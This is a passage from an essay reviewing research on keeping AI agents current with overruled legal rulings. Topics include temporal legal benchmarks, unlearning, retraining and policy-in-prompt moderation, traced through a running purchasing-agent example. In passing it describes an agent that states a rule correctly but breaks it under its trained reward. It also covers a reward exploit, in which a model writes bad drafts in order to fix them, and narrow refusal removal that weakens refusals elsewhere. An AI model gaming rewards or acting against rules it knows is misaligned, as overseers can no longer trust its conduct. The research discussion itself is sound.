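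In *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), Fan, Zhou and colleagues had models recite Chinese legal provisions as they stood in different years between 2000 and 2025. Accuracy was highest for versions from 2021–2022, near the end of the models' training data, and lower for both older and newer ones. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that on LawShift, a benchmark of statutory amendments, models given new provisions still relied on outdated concepts from their training.

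I suspect models default to whichever version of a rule they have seen most often, though none of these studies tested this directly. That would explain why they still apply the old version of a rule that changed last month, but apply a code that has been in force for five years to events that predate it. If so, general-purpose models will tend to apply the March ruling on discounts for some time after September, and may start misjudging old purchases once the new rule is familiar.

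### Newer models

The bias was smaller but still present in the newer models that Huang and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32% on old-law cases and 72% on new-law cases at its highest effort. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41% and 68% at medium effort. Letting it reason for longer didn't help, and its old-law score fell to 33% at its highest effort. The reminder, a simple fix that worked on the older models, might work better on these, but the researchers didn't try it.

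Results from Thailand are more encouraging. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) turned court decisions into questions and graded the answers from 0 to 10 with the Thai bar examiners' scheme, against the law in force when the court decided. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 7.78 when it could search the law of the relevant date, and scored 7.40 from memory alone. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39 with search.

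Those averages include cases where the law never changed, but in 69 of the benchmark's 74 narcotics cases, the court applied law that has since been repealed. Fable 5.1's lowest score in any of the 17 fields, including narcotics, was 7.16. A strong late-2026 model can evidently work with repealed law when the search tool supplies it. However, the software set the date filter, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have chosen the right date itself.

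It matters which version of the law a model gets. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the correct sections of law, once as they stood at the time of the case and once as they stand today. In one case from 2014, a woman had died with no family closer than her sister, who claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The section then in force didn't list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model reading today's text awards the sister money that the court refused.

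Using today's text lowered scores by an average of 0.45 points when an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but did not lower them when it had changed only the wording. When the law had been repealed and today's code contained no text for it, the drop was 0.79 points. Better models had larger drops, presumably because they relied more on the text they were given.

A check on section numbers would have missed nearly all of this, because the same section governs the sister's case before and after the amendment. The models' citation scores (from 0 to 1) fell by only 0.04 on the cases with a changed rule. None of the 53 legal benchmarks the researchers examined tests which version of the law a model applies. A developer who tests an agent on rulings could make the same mistake by checking only that it cites the board's discount rule.

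The Thai and German benchmarks also filter by different dates, the Thai by the date of the court's decision and the German by the date of the events. Either can be correct, depending on the legal system and the kind of rule. Huang and colleagues point out that a date filter can't determine which date to use.

### When the record of overrulings has gaps

A developer might give the agent a list of overturned rulings and have a second model check the agent's answers against it. Such lists are rarely complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when an entry is missing, using internet standards that later ones had replaced. The checking model saw summaries of the old and new standards, with explicit mentions that one had replaced the other removed, and had to decide whether an answer wrongly cited the old one.

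With a correct list, the checkers caught almost every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have done. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so 24 replaced standards appeared as "in force". Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 errors when it had only the two documents, but one when it also had the faulty list. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine.

The list stopped the models from noticing what they could otherwise see. When warned that the list was incomplete, these three models again caught most of what it had made them miss, but they also went back to raising false alarms about documents that had merely been updated. For overrulings, I would accept those false alarms. The board's register should read "no overruling recorded as of this date" and include an explicit warning that it may be incomplete, because the more cautious wording alone didn't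 help in the experiment.

### From answers to conduct

All of these tests ask a model a question about the law. But when the purchasing agent receives an offer of 2% off in October, nobody asks it about the board, so it first has to notice that a ruling applies. The Chinese results suggest that this step is a weak point, since models that knew the rules didn't use them until someone reminded them to think about dates.

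The tested models had also only been exposed to the old rule through descriptions in their training data. The purchasing agent's developer trained it to accept discounts, and its reward model still gives acceptance a higher score. The agent could correctly answer that it must ask the retailer first and then accept the next discount anyway, and none of these benchmarks would detect that.

The tests also don't measure what an agent does when it is unsure. In a benchmark, "unknown" earns no credit or counts as a refusal. For the purchasing agent, stopping to ask the retailer is a good action, and after September it is required. A model that never asks could therefore do more harm than a lower-scoring model that asks whenever it has doubts.

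A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. A developer could give the agent 200 simulated invoices with early-payment offers, half dated before the September decision and half after, and count how often it accepts without asking. In a separate session, the developer could ask the same model what the rule is on each date. If the model gets the rule wrong, it needs the decision in its context or training data. If it states the rule correctly but still accepts discounts dated after the decision without asking, more information is unlikely to help, and the developer has to change the trained behaviour.

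## Experiments on retraining and unlearning

If the purchasing agent can state the September rule but still accepts discounts, its developer has to change the model's weights. The developer can train the model further on newer rulings or remove the effect of the old ones. Researchers have tested both methods, though seldom on rulings that a court had expressly overruled.

### Training in date order

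Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a model may see a judgment from 2015 before one from 1998. *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) instead trained a model in date order, one period at a time, starting with the oldest. This approach gives every example full weight, unlike methods that give old labels less weight, but the newest examples influence the model last.

The six datasets came from 36,500 UK legislative documents, 65,000 EU ones, and 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For legislation, the model had to assign topics such as healthcare or finance, from either a short list or a long one. For the court cases, it had to predict either which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant had invoked or which ones the court found violated, and only the second of these tasks uses rulings as labels.

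Santosh and colleagues first tested whether the age of the data matters by training one model on the older half and another on the newer half. The model trained on the newer half predicted later documents better on every dataset, but a model trained on all the data did better still. In predicting which articles had been violated, the micro-F1 scores were 62.9 with the older half, 64.5 with the newer half and 67.0 with all the data. (Micro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and extra labels.) Discarding the court's older rulings would therefore have lowered the score, even though some of them were out of date.

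The table compares training on shuffled examples with training in date order. The last column adds experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier periods into each new round of training.

| Task | Shuffled | Date order | Date order with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK legislation, 18 topics | 80.6 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| UK legislation, 69 topics | 70.9 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| EU legislation, 21 topics | 78.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
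| EU legislation, 127 topics | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Court cases, articles invoked | 75.3 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Court cases, articles violated | 67.0 | 65.9 | 68.6 |

Training in date order alone improved results on three datasets and worsened them on the other three, including both sets of court cases. Santosh and colleagues attribute the worse results to overfitting to recent data, with the last rounds of training overwriting older patterns that still hold. Methods from continual learning, the study of how to learn new things without losing old ones, reduced the problem. Besides replay, the researchers tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier periods, and two methods (adapters and LoRA) that freeze the original weights and train a small added set.

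In a more realistic test, they repeatedly updated the model and scored it on the next year or two of data. This time, training in date order without a continual-learning method beat shuffling only on the UK data. The continual-learning methods beat both almost everywhere, with some small shortfalls on the articles invoked. LoRA did best overall, followed by replay. But most gains were only a few points, and the standard deviations were often as large.

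None of these experiments isolates the effect of overrulings. Santosh and colleagues point out that doing so in the human rights cases would require nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find. Replay is also risky after a reversal, because if the March ruling is among the stored examples, each round trains the agent to accept discounts again. The developer therefore has to relabel the stored examples before using them.

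### Adding modules as the law changes

*LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) took the idea of frozen weights further. It kept the original weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, unchanged and trained a small added module, called an adapter, on court judgments in date order. When the model's predictions of new text suddenly got worse, the system treated this as a sign that the law or its language had shifted. It then froze the current adapter and added a new one that started as a copy of it.

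LexTempus compares each new text with the texts that trained each module, then merges all the modules, weighting each in inverse proportion to its distance from the new text. If a text is at distance 2 from the September module and 3 from the March module, the merged module is 60% September and 40% March.

Santosh and Vuong trained the system on 15,729 human rights judgments and, separately, on 29,856 judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

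| Method | Human rights | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 3.22 | 5.28 |
| One adapter | 2.53 | 4.72 |
| LexTempus | 2.46 | 4.65 |
| Replay that favours recent judgments | 2.45 | 4.63 |

Replay was very slightly better, and the model trained with it also wrote better continuations of 750 later judgments. But replay updated every weight and needed 30% more training data, while LexTempus trained less than 1% as many weights and stored no old judgments for retraining.

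Perplexity doesn't show whether a model follows the current law, so Santosh and Vuong also looked at two examples. In one, the models wrote reasoning for *L. v. Lithuania*, a case about legal recognition of a transgender person's gender. The human rights court had left such questions largely to governments until *Christine Goodwin v. UK* (2002). LexTempus relied on *Goodwin*, but the replay model relied on a 1990 decision that *Goodwin* superseded. One would expect this failure from replaying old rulings without checking whether they still hold.

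The other example is less convincing. In it, a politician makes hostile remarks about gay people. LexTempus cites a 2020 decision that allowed restrictions on such speech, while the replay model cites a 2015 decision that protected a politician's speech on a different subject. Santosh and Vuong count the replay model's answer as outdated, but the 2020 decision did not overrule the 2015 one, and a lawyer would probably discuss both. Two chosen examples also can't show how often either model gets the law wrong.

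These tests would not reveal a weakness in how LexTempus handles a reversal like the board's. LexTempus merges modules by similarity of text, and the March and September decisions cover the same issue in much the same words, so a new discount case may draw heavily on the March module. The September decision may not even trigger a new module, because a short ruling in familiar language is easy to predict word by word, whatever its outcome.

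### What counts as unlearning

Further training adds the new standard but leaves the old one to fade. Unlearning is supposed to remove it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the term for too many things and should keep it for one. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the part to forget. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on *D* and produces a new model. It succeeds exactly if

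Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) has the same distribution as Train(*D* without *F*).

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Exact equality is rarely attainable for large models, and most researchers accept an approximation. In one common version, every possible outcome *S* must satisfy

P(unlearned model in *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in *S*) + δ,

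and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 20% chance after retraining must have a chance between about 18% and 22% after unlearning. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) uses the same target for mislabelled data, where *F* is whatever a filter has identified as wrong. The aim is to get close to the retrained model for much less computing.

By this definition, training the purchasing agent to reply "I don't know" to questions about early payment is not unlearning, and neither is blocking the word "permitted" with a filter. Yoon and colleagues would call the first refusal and the second an inference-time intervention. The difference matters in practice because, in studies they cite, paraphrased questions, a little further training, or even compressing the weights brought back information that a model had supposedly forgotten.

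Yoon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that it's often enough for a model not to answer, since many users of unlearning only want to stop it from revealing something. They agree that this can be a sensible goal, but want people to call it something other than unlearning. Another is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison. They propose comparing with the best available substitute, such as a version saved before *F* entered the training, and stating what that substitute is.

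This substitute suits the purchasing agent well. The agent was trained on the March ruling in May, during a late stage of training. If the developer kept the version from before that stage, it can repeat the stage with corrected data, using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train the whole model. This shortcut isn't available for a general-purpose model that picked up an overruled precedent from thousands of web pages.

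For overruled rulings, the most important objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong goal. A model that has lost information may invent an answer, or it may give the same answer as before because the information also appears elsewhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that unlearning is only meant to remove the influence of *F*, and that anyone who wants more has a different objective. This defends the definition, but it also implies that someone who wants an agent to follow the current rule needs something other than unlearning.

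### Deleting, replacing or adding

Suppose the developer makes the model perfectly unlearn the March ruling on the day of the September reversal. The model no longer has a ruling on early-payment discounts, but it still has the May ruling that permits bulk discounts and many examples of agents accepting lower prices. It will quite likely infer that early-payment discounts are fine too. The unlearning has worked by the definition, because a model that had never seen the March ruling would draw the same inference.

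A model that has forgotten a ruling also can't explain past decisions made under it. If an auditor asks in November whether the agent was allowed to accept a discount in June, the correct answer is "yes, under the March ruling", but the model has to guess.

The developer can also replace the old label with the new one, or keep the March ruling with its dates and add that the board reversed it.

| Question to the model | Delete the March ruling | Replace its label | Keep it and add the reversal |
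|---|---|---|---|
| May the agent accept a discount in October? | Depends on related rulings | No | No, if the model applies what it has read |
| Did the June purchase break the rule at the time? | No basis for an answer | Yes (wrong) | No |
| Why did the rule change? | Unknown | Unknown | Can explain, if the record gives reasons |

Deleting overturned rulings works best when many new rulings already exist, and worst just after a reversal. Replacing them trains the agent to apply the new standard immediately but falsifies the record. Adding the reversal keeps the record intact, but models often fail to apply a rule they have learned unless prompted, as the Chinese tests of old and new statutes showed.

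Combining the last two options seems best. The examples that train the agent's conduct should carry the new label, and separate dated examples should teach the history. This judgement is based on how the options work, since the experiments below compare only some of them.

### Replacing labels without retraining

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to replace the labels a model learned from without repeating its training. Older methods often split the data into slices, trained a separate model on each, and retrained only the models whose slices contained deleted examples. This saves little when many examples change. With 20 slices, changing 150 examples is enough to affect nearly every slice, and an overruling can easily affect more examples than that.

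Warnecke and colleagues start from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Write *L*(θ) for the total loss of a model with weights θ, *Z* for the affected examples with their old labels, and *Z′* for the same examples with new labels. Retraining on the corrected data would minimise

*L*(θ) + (loss on *Z′*) − (loss on *Z*).

A single update to the existing weights, calculated from how the two extra terms change with the weights, approximates the result. If *Z′* is empty, the same formula deletes the examples.

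Replacing an example's label can change a model more than deleting the example. Suppose a model has a single adjustable score and gives "permitted" a probability of 90%. An example labelled "permitted" pushes the score up with a force of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the prediction is already close to the label. Deleting the example removes that push. Relabelling it "violation" removes the push and adds another of 0.9 in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1. In a single small update, relabelling therefore moves the model ten times as far as deletion.

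For simple models such as logistic regression, Warnecke and colleagues prove a limit on how far the updated model can differ from a retrained one. They can't prove this for neural networks, including language models, but in their experiments with such networks the update was much faster than retraining and reached similar accuracy. A developer who can repeat the last stage of training in a few hours may not save enough time to justify the loss of certainty.

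### When some stale labels stay hidden

All these methods assume that the developer knows which examples to change. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the developer has found only some of the bad examples. Retraining without the known ones is then no longer the ideal, because the model still learns the same thing from the bad examples that remain. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) restates the problem in terms of the share of bad examples found, and notes that it gets harder as that share falls.

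Goel and colleagues damaged image datasets in two ways. In the poisoning test, they added a small white pattern to some images and gave them all the same wrong label, so that a model learned to give that label whenever the pattern appeared. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels on half the images in each of two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then ran several unlearning methods with 10% to 100% of the damaged images identified.

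When Goel and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data, retraining without the known poisoned images did nothing useful until they had identified at least 80% of them. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights most closely tied to the known bad examples, removed the poison with only 10% identified. But it lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 points on one dataset, and it failed completely on the swapped labels. They found that a few weights carried most of the poison's effect, while the effect of the swapped labels was spread over many, which likely explains why the method worked only on the poison.

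Overruled rulings look more like the swapped labels, because the facts of an early-payment case resemble those of many other purchases and no artificial pattern marks the stale examples. Retraining on the swapped labels worked steadily better as a larger share of them was identified, which is mildly encouraging. But Goel and colleagues drew their identified examples at random from all the bad ones, whereas a keyword search can miss a whole group, such as the rebate cases in the earlier example.

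Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoned data, even though they were given every poisoned example.

When a ruling is overturned, the correct label is usually known, which is an advantage over the problem Goel and colleagues posed. Scrub, a method that pushes a model away from its old answers, did much better in their tests on a medical dataset with only two labels, where ruling out one gives the other, than on images with many classes. Pushing a model away from "permitted" has the same benefit if the board's only other verdict is "violation", but if the board has instead set a $50,000 threshold, the old label alone doesn't determine the new one.

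### Retired programming functions

The closest large test of removing superseded knowledge comes from software. Programming libraries regularly retire, or deprecate, functions and name replacements, as when PyTorch replaced `torch.norm` with `torch.linalg.norm`. Models trained on old code keep suggesting the retired functions. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested eight unlearning methods on such functions, using three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights.

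The researchers began with 145 retired functions in eight Python libraries and collected 65,596 pieces of real code in which a programmer had used the replacement. They cut each piece off just before the replacement appeared and had each model complete it five times. They kept a piece for a given model only if at least one completion used the retired function, so that the model had the habit the methods were supposed to remove. This left about 15,400 cases across the three models. They used half for unlearning and the other half to test whether the effect carried over to new code.

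The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the retired function, so the model becomes less likely to produce it. Gradient difference adds training on an acceptable completion that the model had produced itself. Other methods train on random answers, teach the model to prefer "I don't know", or limit how much its other outputs can change. Liu and colleagues also tested AdaLoRA-L, an editing method that trains the model to give the named replacement.

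The table averages results over the three models. The first two columns of figures come from the half of the cases not used for unlearning. The third gives the share of similar but unrelated prompts on which the model used the same function as before, and the last gives the score on a general programming test.

| Method | Retired function | Named replacement | Unrelated function kept | Programming test |
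|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 17% | – | 47% |
| Gradient difference | 4% | 23% | 86% | 47% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 14% | 24% | 93% | 48% |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 11% | 23% | 91% | 43% |
| Ascent with a limit on other changes | 9% | 18% | 76% | 46% |
| Moving probability to other words | 9% | 11% | 71% | 42% |
| Gradient ascent | 6% | 12% | 65% | 43% |
| Simplified negative preference optimisation | 4% | 8% | 61% | 39% |
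| Random answers | 0.3% | 0.3% | 49% | 6% |
| Editing in the replacement | 0.5% | 66% | 48% | 4% |

Training on random answers almost eliminated the retired functions, but only because it ruined the model. In one example, four of its five completions were empty. Gradient difference gave the best balance and took about eight hours on a single graphics processor. Its advantage probably comes from the acceptable completions, which show the model what to do instead. A developer who wants the purchasing agent to stop accepting discounts should likewise train it on good examples of asking the retailer.

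Editing produced by far the most replacements but severely damaged other abilities. One of the three models fell from 57% to zero on the programming test. This is evidence against using that method to force thousands of replacements into a model, but it doesn't show that all label replacement is harmful. Liu and colleagues didn't test retraining on corrected labels mixed with ordinary data, which is a different procedure, or adding notices that a function had been retired.

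The timing of the retirement also mattered. For two of the models, some functions were retired only after the training data ended, so those functions were still current in all the code the models had learned from. After gradient difference, one model still used these functions in 16% of completions, compared with 3% for functions retired earlier. For the other model, the figures were 12% and 2%. The comparison covers only three late-retired functions for one model and seven for the other, but the same situation arises with overrulings. A model trained in May can't have learned about a ruling's reversal in September, so its reliance on that ruling may be among the harder habits to remove.

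This was suppression rather than unlearning, by the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend. Liu and colleagues counted the absence of the retired function as success and had no retrained model for comparison.

### How far code resembles norms

A retired function resembles an overturned ruling in that a recognised authority announces the change on a known date, the training data contains many examples of the old practice, and the model keeps following it. Both cases also test what a model does by default rather than what it can say about the rules.

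But a retired function often still works for a while, and it may be the right choice for someone with an old version of the library. A program can also count how often the function appears by searching for its name, whereas the purchasing agent's acceptance of an early payment could be described in many ways.

Unlearning a ruling also differs from unlearning a function in how many correct alternatives remain. A programmer who can't use `torch.norm` has several other ways to measure a distance, so Liu and colleagues count it as a loss when a model keeps only one of them. Gradient difference preserved about 35% of the other functions the models had used in the same places, and editing preserved about 4%. A ruling on whether conduct is a violation usually leaves only one correct answer, so steering the model towards that answer loses less variety. Damage to unrelated abilities would be just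 as serious, though, for example if an agent stopped accepting discounts but could no longer read an invoice.

Code also has no equivalent of a closed case, because nobody needs a model to recall which function used to be correct in order to decide whether a programmer deserves a penalty. The coding results are therefore better evidence about how to change an agent's conduct than about how to update a model that judges past conduct.

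### Withdrawing one prohibition

The September decision made the rule stricter, but a board can also lift a prohibition. Suppose it decides that agents may accept small promotional gifts from suppliers, which it used to forbid. The developer then has to train the agent to stop refusing them, which might also make it less strict about other things.

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or general safety, and then tested them in others, such as bias and privacy. Refusals fell in the chosen area, as intended, but also in some of the other areas. Removing refusals about safety had a wider effect than removing those about cybersecurity. The effect spread more between areas that the models represented similarly internally, which suggests that removing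 one prohibition is most likely to weaken those the model represents as similar to it.

Adding examples of proper refusals from the affected areas to the training data restored much of the lost caution, but not all of it. For the gifts ruling, the developer should include cases that the board still forbids, such as cash payments and expensive holidays, and test the agent on them separately afterwards. Both models were fairly small, and requests for harmful content differ from purchasing rules, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Even so, the precaution takes little work, since the board's rulings on bribes already provide the examples.

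## Experiments that keep the standard outside the model's weights

Retraining and unlearning both try to remove an old ruling from a model's weights. A developer could instead keep rulings out of the weights and give the purchasing agent the current standard each time it handles an offer. After the September reversal, someone would edit a document or database, and the agent would have the new rule for the next invoice. This approach has worked well in some experiments, but in others, models given the current information still used the old.

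### A written policy in the prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* explains that a developer can put the moderation guidelines in the prompt, sometimes with a few labelled examples, instead of training a model on labelled posts. The model applies the guidelines to each post, so the developer only has to change the text when the policy changes. The purchasing agent's developer would replace "An agent may accept an early-payment discount without asking" with "An agent must ask its principal before accepting an early-payment discount."

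However, one badly worded sentence in a prompt can affect every decision, whereas when a model learns from thousands of labels, the correct ones can outweigh a few annotators' mistakes. *Policy-as-Prompt* also cites experiments in which models' performance changed when researchers replaced paragraphs with bullet points, or altered only capitalisation and spacing. After editing a rule, the developer should therefore rerun a fixed set of test cases, including some that the revision shouldn't affect.

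OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two released models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights, built to read a developer's policy along with each text and reason about it before choosing a label. In the main test, described in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model received several policies at once and got credit only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

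The strict scoring makes the models look less accurate on each policy than they are. With five policies and independent errors, a model that got each policy right 86% of the time would score only 47%. But a purchasing agent also has to follow many rules at once, and breaking one is enough to cause trouble. According to TechInformed, the report acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the time and computing power needed for each decision can rule out constant use.

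OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) later added ready-made safety policies written as prompts. These save work, but a developer who copies one has to replace the copy whenever the original changes.

### Training a model to read the policy

A model with a policy in its prompt may make little use of it, because it can label most hateful posts correctly by recognising what hateful posts usually look like. The policy then makes a difference only in unusual cases. *CoPE* describes a remedy called contradictory example training. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label, and the same text appears with different policies and opposite labels. For example, one hate speech policy might prohibit even subtle slights against many groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. An insult violates the first but not the second,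 so a model that ignores the policy will get one of the two examples wrong.

The researchers worked in seven areas, including harassment and self-harm. For each area they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. In some areas they also made three to five small variants of each version, for instance by dropping one protected group. To find unclear wording, they had a language model reword a policy, used an automated tool to label the same texts under both wordings, and read only the texts where the labels differed. They then clarified the policy and repeated this until the two sets of labels nearly always matched.

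The resulting model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, outputs 1 or 0 for a given policy and text. The researchers tested it on texts and policy variants they had kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores.

| Area | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside benchmark | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
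| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the more useful result is that a small model can learn to follow policies it has never seen. But the unseen policies were variants of the training policies, and the same labelling process produced most of the test labels. CoPE only tied with GPT-4o on the outside benchmark.

This method would turn the outdated labels in a review board's file into useful training data. The developer would pair each old ruling with the text of the standard in force at the time, so "permitted" would appear with the March standard and "violation" with the September one. Both labels would then be correct, and training on them would teach the model that the verdict depends on the text. If the board changed the standard again, the model might apply the new one without further training.

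The method needs policies clear enough that independent readers nearly always agree on how to apply them (an F1 of at least 0.9 between readers). The researchers also left out policies that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. A duty to ask before accepting an early-payment discount would qualify, but many legal standards are closer to a duty to act in good faith, which would not.

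*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used vaguer principles, such as being friendly or presenting information accessibly. The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each training prompt came with a random selection from a pool of 125 principles, so a model could not rely on learning one fixed set. The model wrote a draft, criticised it against the principles, and revised it if necessary. In the first stage of training, the models imitated examples of this process. In the second, they received a reward when a judge model rated the revision above the draft. A model could exploit that reward by writing bad drafts and then fixing them, so the researchers also penalised drafts that were worse than the original model's answers.

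They then tested the models on 16 principles left out of training. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the original models, which had the same principles in their prompts. When the prompts also guided the original models through the steps of criticism and revision, the trained models still won 66.8% to 86.9% of the time. Results in finance were more mixed. The trained models won 51.5% to 82.4% of comparisons there against the original models with the simpler prompts. In a smaller check with human readers, the majority preferred the trained model in about 85% of comparisons.

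These results are weaker evidence about reversals than CoPE's. An answer can be both friendly and accessible, so the models rarely had to give opposite answers under different principles, and Bell and colleagues didn't test replacing a principle with its opposite. They also note that their models have no explicit way to rank principles. If the March and September rulings were both in the prompt, the developer couldn't rely on the model to apply the one that prevails, so removing the March ruling would be safer.

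### Voting by similar past cases

CaseLaw, the moderation system that Lu and colleagues built for RedNote, stores past decisions outside the model instead of a written rule. It decides a new post in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap reduces the post to a short record of its topic, its main claim, its style and usually six to eight suspicious phrases in the original wording. Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts and then froze it.
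2. A second frozen model converts the record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar records get similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own current label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post.

Every case has its own threshold for "similar enough". Cases that only hint at hostility have higher thresholds, so they vote only on very close matches. Write *s* for a case's similarity to the new post and τ for its threshold. The votes for a label ℓ are then

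*n*(ℓ) = number of the 16 cases that have label ℓ and *s* ≥ τ,

and the label with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the label whose voters have the higher average similarity wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human.

Here is how a smaller version of the vote might work for a new offer to the purchasing agent, using the five most similar cases after the September reversal.

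| Past case | Similarity | Threshold | Current label | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% off for paying in 10 days | 0.93 | 0.80 | Violation | Yes |
| 3% off for paying in 7 days | 0.90 | 0.85 | Violation | Yes |
| 1% off for paying at once | 0.84 | 0.88 | Violation | No |
| 5% off for a bulk order | 0.82 | 0.75 | Permitted | Yes |
| Free delivery on a large order | 0.70 | 0.80 | Permitted | No |

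The verdict is "violation" by two votes to one. If staff had relabelled the first case but missed the second, the verdict would have been "permitted" by two votes to one.

The main experiment used the 50,000 RedNote posts, which 20 moderators had sorted into four risk levels, from safe to high. The policy revision added four exemptions, which covered, for example, posts about missing a former partner and factual posts about one individual that didn't generalise to all men or all women. Posts that met an exemption moved to a lower risk level, which accounts for the 10,000 changed labels. Lu and colleagues then compared methods on 5,000 test posts, first with the original labels and then with the revised ones.

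The table shows each method's precision (of the posts given a label, the share that belong under it), averaged over the four levels. The last column is a rough estimate, explained below, of the score each method would get without an update.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy | Expected with no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 68.7% |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned model with a case library) | 79.5% | 66.0% | 65.0% |
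| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 63.3% |
| Prompt with examples from an unchanged library | 64.9% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Llama Guard (general safety model) | 58.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Prompt with policy information only | 49.8% | 45.9% | 43.2% |

Recall, the share of posts at each level that a method finds, also fell less for CaseLaw (from 83.9% to 82.8%) than for the fine-tuned model (from 76.6% to 65.6%).

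The comparison is probably unfair to the other methods, because CaseLaw's library received the revised labels. Lu and colleagues deliberately left the library for the prompt with examples unchanged and used Llama Guard unmodified. They don't report retraining the fine-tuned model on the revised labels or updating Class-RAG's library.

A rough calculation suggests that they did neither. Suppose a method that scored *p* under the original policy learns nothing about the revision. It still scores *p* on the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same. On the other 20% its old answers are wrong, except where an earlier mistake happens to match the new label. If mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong labels, the expected score is

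0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)/3.

This estimate treats average precision as if it were accuracy, but it is within about half a point of the real scores for the two methods that certainly had no revised labels, and within two points for the fine-tuned model and Class-RAG. The large drops for the fine-tuned model and Class-RAG are therefore about as large as expected for systems that nobody had updated, and they don't show that retraining would have failed.

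The scores under the original policy are a fairer comparison, because the libraries and the training data were up to date. Under that policy, CaseLaw beat the fine-tuned model by 7.4 points and Class-RAG by 5.1. To measure the benefit after a policy change, someone would have to retrain the fine-tuned model on the revised labels and compare the time and cost as well as the scores.

Policy information alone gave weak results, which suggests that written rules may not be enough to separate four levels of risk. Examples helped a great deal, even with the same underlying model.

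### Maintaining the library

CaseLaw avoids retraining but still needs relabelling. If the revised labels were spread evenly over the dataset, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed a new label. Lu and colleagues describe how moderators can search for these cases by keyword or by similarity to a few sample posts, then read the results, update the labels and reasons, and save a version history. The main experiment didn't test this search, because every affected post already had a revised label. In practice the search will miss some cases, and each missed case can count towards the decision on every similar post with its old label. Meta has had a comparable problem with a database for matching banned images.

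The library's size and make-up also matter. With 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, the average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 64.0%, which is discouraging for a review board that decides a few hundred cases a year. When three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library, the score fell to 69.5%. When Lu and colleagues gave the most common label eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%.

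An overruling can easily produce that kind of imbalance. If the developer adds 100 new discount rulings to 900 old ones without relabelling the old ones, about 14 of the 16 most similar cases will count toward the overruled answer. Moving the rulings out of the weights doesn't fix this, since the old cases outnumber the new ones just as they would in training.

NoteCap could also preserve part of an old standard. Its extractor selects phrases that seem relevant to risk, and it was trained before the policy changed. If a new standard depends on a fact that didn't matter under the old one, such as invoice size, the extractor may leave that fact out of the record. New labels can't fix this, because two cases that now deserve different labels would have the same record.

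Deleting a case, at least, is easy. Once staff remove it from the library, the vote comes out exactly as if the case had never been there. Unlearning methods for large models can rarely guarantee this.

### Learning whose rulings count

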